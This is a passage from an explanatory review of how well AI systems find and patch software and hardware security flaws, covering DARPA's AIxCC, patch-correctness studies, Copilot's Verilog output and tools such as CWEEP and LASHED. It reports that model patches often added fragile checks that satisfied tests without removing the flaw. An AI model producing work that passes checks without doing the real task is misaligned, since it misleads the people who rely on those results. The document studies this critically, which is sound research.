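By 2025, automated systems had overcome some of these limits. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year competition called the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) for systems that secure open-source software. The systems had to find flaws, prove they existed and patch them. According to Trail of Bits (2025), a security company whose system came second, the rules prohibited human help.

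DARPA (2024) reported that in the semifinal, the systems found 22 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 15. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. Because these counts combine all the teams, they don't show what any one system could do.

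In the 2021 experiment, people had to tell the models where each flaw was, and the models could change only one place in one file. The finalists' systems found the flaws themselves, in codebases far too large to fit in a 2021 model's prompt. Better models were only part of the reason. Andrew Carney, who ran the competition for DARPA, told Cybersecurity Dive that the teams had combined language models with traditional static and dynamic analysis (dynamic analysis examines a program as it runs). Tan and his co-authors had recommended a similar approach for Copilot, and had written in the repair paper that a complete system would need better tests and a way to locate bugs.

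The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java but none of the six in C. Six is a small sample, but the 12 historical flaws in the 2021 study were also in C. Success on planted flaws or in other languages is therefore weak evidence that the problems the study found with those historical flaws have been solved.

### Are the newer patches correct?

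In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a 2026 study from the password-manager company 1Password, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complex flaws. The flaws were recent, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. This was a sensible precaution, since Tan and his co-authors had found the correct fix for the `tiffcrop` flaw in their small model's training data.

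A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behaviour. The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%, according to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*. The actual rate was 26.0%, according to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. In 53.9% of cases the patch left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both.

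The wrong patches were much like those of 2021. Mierczuk and colleagues found that the models often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths through the code, or added fragile checks that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Some patches also subtly changed what the program did.

Trail of Bits disputed the result in September 2026. According to Wheeler's summary of its review, some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to test, and the models ran only at their default reasoning setting. After excluding cases where a model seemed to have used the developers' published fix, Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the flaw.

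These criticisms are serious, and a well-instructed model would probably do better than 26%. But the 86% comes from a much weaker test, similar to replaying the crashing input in 2021. A patch can block one exploit but leave another open or break something else. The same problem affects other measurements. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that patches can stop a crash without fixing the bug, and that benchmark scores often don't reflect the difference.

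The six flaws were also unusually hard, so even a fair success rate for them would be weak evidence about simple repairs, which models could sometimes manage in 2021. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that judging a patch for a complex flaw often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one. If they are right, a model that produces dozens of plausible patches may take up more of an expert's time than it saves, unless better tests can reject most of the bad ones first. Pearce and colleagues had suggested fuzzing for this purpose.

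## Why hardware design raises risks of its own

Chip designers can rarely correct a bad patch by shipping another, as software developers usually can. A synthesis tool turns their Verilog into logic gates, which a factory then makes in silicon. Ahmad, Thakur and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fixing Hardware Security Bugs with Large Language Models* that nobody can patch the circuit after that. Kwan and Tan (2026), in *CWEEP*, cite a rule of thumb that fixing a bug costs about ten times more at each later stage of development. They add that engineers have proposed ways to patch hardware in the field, but that most designs don't include them.

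That makes a hardware flaw more expensive, though not more likely. In the Copilot study, Pearce and colleagues gave other reasons for concern. Verilog is less popular than Python or C, so models have less of it to learn from. Whether a circuit is secure can depend on timing and on facts that aren't in the file, such as which signals need protection. The checking tools were also "rudimentary", partly because MITRE added hardware weaknesses to its catalogue only in 2020.

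An example that Ahmad and colleagues adapted from MITRE's catalogue shows how timing matters. A register, which is a small store for a few bits, should accept new data only from user 4. At each tick of the clock, the flawed Verilog first copies in the data if a permission flag is set, and then sets the flag according to the user's number. So the flag that decides each write is left over from the previous tick. If the flag starts at 0, this can happen:

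| Tick | User | Flag at the moment of writing | Result | Flag afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (allowed) | 0 | Write refused | 1 |
| 2 | 2 (not allowed) | 1 | Write accepted | 0 |

Swapping the two lines fixes the bug. When the researchers asked a Codex model to fix it, one of its answers repeated the two lines in the wrong order. That answer passed the functional test but failed the security test.

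### Copilot's Verilog

The Copilot study had 18 hardware scenarios, three for each of six weaknesses. These are the totals from the scenario counts of Pearce and colleagues:

| Weakness | Valid programs | Vulnerable programs | Vulnerable top suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug mode overrides a lock (CWE-1234) | 42 | 16 (38%) | 2 |
| Undocumented features (CWE-1242) | 42 | 4 (10%) | 0 |
| Gaps in a state machine (CWE-1245) | 41 | 2 (5%) | 1 |
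| Faulty comparison, for example of passwords (CWE-1254) | 7 | 2 (29%) | 1 |
| Security register not set on reset (CWE-1271) | 28 | 10 (36%) | 1 |
| Faulty security identifiers (CWE-1294) | 38 | 22 (58%) | 2 |
| All | 198 | 56 (28%) | 7 |

(A state machine is a circuit that moves between a fixed set of states, such as "waiting" and "done".)

The 28% is well below the 44% for software weaknesses, but it doesn't show that Copilot was safer at hardware, partly because most of its Verilog was unusable. Of a possible 450 completions, 198 (44%) were valid, compared with 80% for the software weaknesses. Copilot used keywords from languages that look like Verilog, and it mixed up `wire`, a plain connection, with `reg`, which can hold a value. One password scenario produced no valid programs. Scenarios with few valid programs have little effect on the overall rate, which rises to 32% if the 17 scenarios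 that produced any are weighted equally.

The choice of weaknesses matters more. Undocumented features and state machines accounted for 83 of the valid programs but only 6 of the vulnerable ones. Without them, 50 of the 115 valid programs were vulnerable, or 43%, almost the same as the software rate.

MITRE had no list of the most dangerous hardware weaknesses at the time, so the team picked six that it could judge by hand. Pearce and colleagues call these six "straightforward" in their Black Hat slides. The selection therefore leaves out the weaknesses that depend most on outside context, the ones that should make hardware especially hard. The researchers also conceded that some of their hand markings were debatable.

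One scenario does fit the argument about timing. Copilot had to write a register that reveals a key for exactly one clock cycle after the circuit grants access, and all 12 of its valid programs were vulnerable. A single scenario can't show how common such errors are.

### The register that lost its lock

Chips store many security settings in registers, and a lock bit should prevent any changes to them after start-up. Debug modes, which engineers use to look inside a chip, are a common way around the lock. In a typical flawed design, the register accepts new data if `write & (~lock | debug)` is true, so a write succeeds if either the lock is off or debug mode is on. The correct condition is `write & ~lock`.

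In one scenario, Copilot had to write code that stored data in such a register only when the lock was off, and 8 of 14 valid programs were vulnerable. In another, the prompt already contained the locked register and a comment specifying that data should be written to it in debug mode when a "trusted" signal was high. Copilot's top suggestion was `else if (debug_mode & trusted)`, followed by the write. This lets debug mode override the lock, but the researchers reasonably marked it as safe because the prompt specified that behaviour and the code checked the trusted signal. A tool that analyses only the circuit can't tell whether such an override is deliberate or a flaw.

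At Black Hat, Pearce and colleagues traced one of Copilot's suggestions for this weakness through to the finished circuit. The synthesis tool had removed the lock and control signals as irrelevant.

Synthesis tools delete any signal that can't affect the circuit's output. Suppose the code writes new data to a register when the lock is off, but ends with a plain `else` that writes the same data when the lock is on. The register behaves the same either way, so the tool deletes the lock as a routine optimisation. The chip then has no lock, even though the Verilog still shows one.

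### Early checks without a language model

Tan and his co-authors, with engineers from Intel, tried to supply some of the missing tools in *Don't CWEAT It* (Ahmad, Liu and colleagues, 2022). They sorted MITRE's 96 hardware weaknesses by how a tool could detect them, and judged that static analysis could find only 11 from the code alone, without knowing the designer's intentions. The others needed extra information, simulation or an expert, or didn't originate in the code.

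Their tool, CWEAT, scanned for five types of weakness. It used signal names to guess which parts mattered for security, looking for "lock" but ignoring "clock", for example, and then searched for suspicious patterns around them. They ran it on a system-on-chip (a processor and its supporting circuits in one design) from Hack@DAC 2021, a contest in which people hunt for planted bugs. CWEAT gave 53 warnings, of which the researchers confirmed 11. A commercial checker gave 597, nearly all from rules unrelated to security.

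Across four such designs, 35 of 144 warnings (24%) were right, 90 were wrong and 19 could not be judged without more information. The team simulated an attack on one of the confirmed flaws, going further than the Copilot study had. In that flaw, one entry in a table of register locks was controlled by a different bit from the rest. Under a particular configuration, untrusted software could rewrite that entry and expose the chip's encryption modules.

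The latest version, CWEEP, scans for 14 weaknesses and still uses no language model, mainly to keep it quick and cheap. Kwan and Tan judged 31 of its 51 warnings on the 2021 contest chip to be correct (61%), and 17 of 33 on the 2018 one (52%). They had refined their patterns and keywords on the 2021 chip, so the 2018 rate is probably the better guide to how CWEEP would do on a new design. Both rates are clearly better than CWEAT's. But neither rate measures how many flaws the tool missed, since nobody has a complete list. Kwan and Tan don't intend CWEEP to replace human review.

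### Training on Verilog and repairing it

If a model writes poor Verilog because it was trained on too little of it, training on more should help. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Automated Verilog RTL Code Generation* (Thakur, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) describes training existing models further on code from GitHub and Verilog textbooks. It reports an overall gain of 25.9% in syntactically correct code. One of the retrained models, based on the open model CodeGen, beat Codex by 6.5% overall in tests of whether the circuits worked.

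The group published VeriGen, its CodeGen-based Verilog model, in 2024. A review, *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025), lists it among more than 20 models specialised for Verilog. But Thakur and colleagues' two gains are in syntax and function, so they don't show whether the extra training made the output safer.

The hardware repair study applied the method of the team's earlier software study to ten Verilog bugs. Four came from MITRE's examples, three were bugs the researchers had put into OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, and three came from the 2021 contest chip. Four models wrote 20,000 repairs, and Ahmad and colleagues found that 6,376 (31.9%) passed both functional and security tests. Every bug had at least one successful repair. The best model succeeded 47.4% of the time, and CodeGen 6.7%. (These are the results of the 2023 version. A journal version followed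 in 2024 as *On Hardware Security Bug Code Fixes by Prompting Large Language Models*.)

People told the models where each bug was, and the most successful style of prompt nearly stated the fix. For the locked register, it read "Write data if write signal high and lock signal is low". Success with that prompt shows that a model can turn an expert's diagnosis into Verilog, which is useful, but the diagnosis is often the difficult part. The hardest bug for the models to repair was the only one that required deleting a line without replacing it.

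One of the ten bugs may not have been a bug. The code wakes a waiting processor core when an interrupt arrives or when somebody requests debug mode, and a comment there says that the core should wake to enter debug mode. CWEAT had flagged the same line in 2022, but Ahmad and colleagues left open whether it was a bug because that depended on the chip's specification. In the repair study, the correct fix was to remove the debug request from the condition, so a repair that counted as a success could have removed a feature the designers wanted.

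Later work gives the model more information. In *Adding Context to LLM-Guided Verilog Repair*, Elnaggar and Tan compared four prompting strategies that supply different amounts of context, such as simulation output. This output can show a model how the circuit misbehaves, but it can't show what the designers intended unless somebody has written that into the test.

### LASHED: a model and a checker together

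In *LASHED* (Ahmad, Pearce and colleagues, 2025), Tan and his co-authors paired a language model with static analysis, much as they had recommended for Copilot in 2021. The method has three steps.

1. **The model picks out the signals that matter.** It gets the Verilog and MITRE's description of a weakness. In a module that moves data around memory, for example, it listed the registers that needed protection, the lock signals that should protect them and the conditions for a reset. CWEAT had to guess such things from names.
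2. **A conventional tool tests those signals.** For some weaknesses this is a linter, which looks for suspicious constructions. One warning led to a debug port that checked only 32 bits of a longer secret, which leaves an attacker at most about 4.3 billion values to try. For other weaknesses, LASHED fills in a template to make an assertion, such as "while the lock bit is 1, this register keeps its value at the next tick". A formal verification tool then checks whether the circuit can ever break that rule.
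3. **The model reviews the violations.** It discards those that seem harmless and explains the security problem in the others.

The model supplies context that static analysis lacks, and the verification tool tests output that would otherwise go unchecked. FLAG, the team's earlier bug finder, has no such check. But an error in the first step still affects the final result. If the model picks the wrong signal as the lock, the verification tool will correctly report that the circuit breaks a rule, but one the circuit was never meant to follow.

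The results vary accordingly:

| Weakness | Flagged | Plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Debug port with poor access control (CWE-1191) | 45 | 45 (100%) |
| Lock bit that can be changed (CWE-1231) | 53 | 15 (28%) |
| Security controls without a lock (CWE-1233) | 414 | 188 (45%) |
| Internal data exposed in debug mode (CWE-1244) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Leaks through physical side channels (CWE-1300) | 23 | 21 (91%) |
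| All | 545 | 277 (51%) |

Results were worst for changeable lock bits because the model repeatedly misidentified ordinary control and status registers as locks. This helped reduce the share of plausible flags to 10% on one of the four chips.

Some of the 277 are repeats, because Ahmad and colleagues scanned each chip eight times for each weakness, using two OpenAI models and four kinds of prompt, and could count the same flaw each time. Their recommended set-up used GPT-4o, gave it an example of the weakness and asked it to reconsider its first answer. In that set-up, 35 of 40 flags (87.5%) were plausible. But they judged the flags by eye and chose this set-up as the best of the eight on the same four chips, so a new design would probably give a lower figure.

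Without the example, asking the model to reconsider cut false alarms from 103 to 55, but it also cut plausible findings from 80 to 54. Losing a third of the plausible findings might be acceptable for a website, which is easy to fix later, but a chip design team might sensibly accept the extra false alarms to keep those findings.

### Does the argument hold in 2026?

According to *HardSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for security awareness in generated hardware code, many current models write designs that work but lack critical protections. The shortage of Verilog to learn from therefore now looks less important. Even a generic reminder about security brought notable improvements, which suggests that the models had relevant knowledge but didn't use it. In the 2021 software test, adding "in a secure manner" made no clear difference. A company can easily add such a reminder, but a generic reminder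 doesn't identify which of a chip's signals are secret.

The argument about context has held up better. Kwan and Tan examined the 32 hardware weaknesses for which MITRE gives code examples and judged 14 unsuitable for static analysis without knowledge of the particular design. The tools are much better than in 2021, but four or five of every ten CWEEP warnings on the contest chips were still wrong.

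Tests of language models on contest chips have also become harder to trust. In *AttackonCTF*, Rostami, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models detected 83% of the bugs in such designs, but did so by something like comparing code line by line rather than by reasoning about security. Rewriting 10% of the code without changing its function halved their detection accuracy, and rewriting all of it cut accuracy by 78.6%. A company's new chip has no public bug-free version to compare with, so a high score on a contest chip may be a poor guide to how well a model would find bugs in the new one.

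This casts some doubt on the repair study, which took three of its ten bugs from the 2021 contest chip. The doubt seems to apply less to LASHED, whose flags were plausible 55% of the time on the contest chip and 50% on OpenTitan, a much larger design that didn't come from a contest.

*LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems*, which Karri co-wrote, cites research on how to test models that may have seen the answers in training. *Hwe-bench* (2026) has 417 repair tasks based on bugs that developers fixed in six open-source hardware projects. An AI agent has to work with the whole project instead of a single module, which is much closer to a designer's job than working on ten known bugs with their locations marked. But the developers' fixes are public too, so a model could have learned some of them in training.
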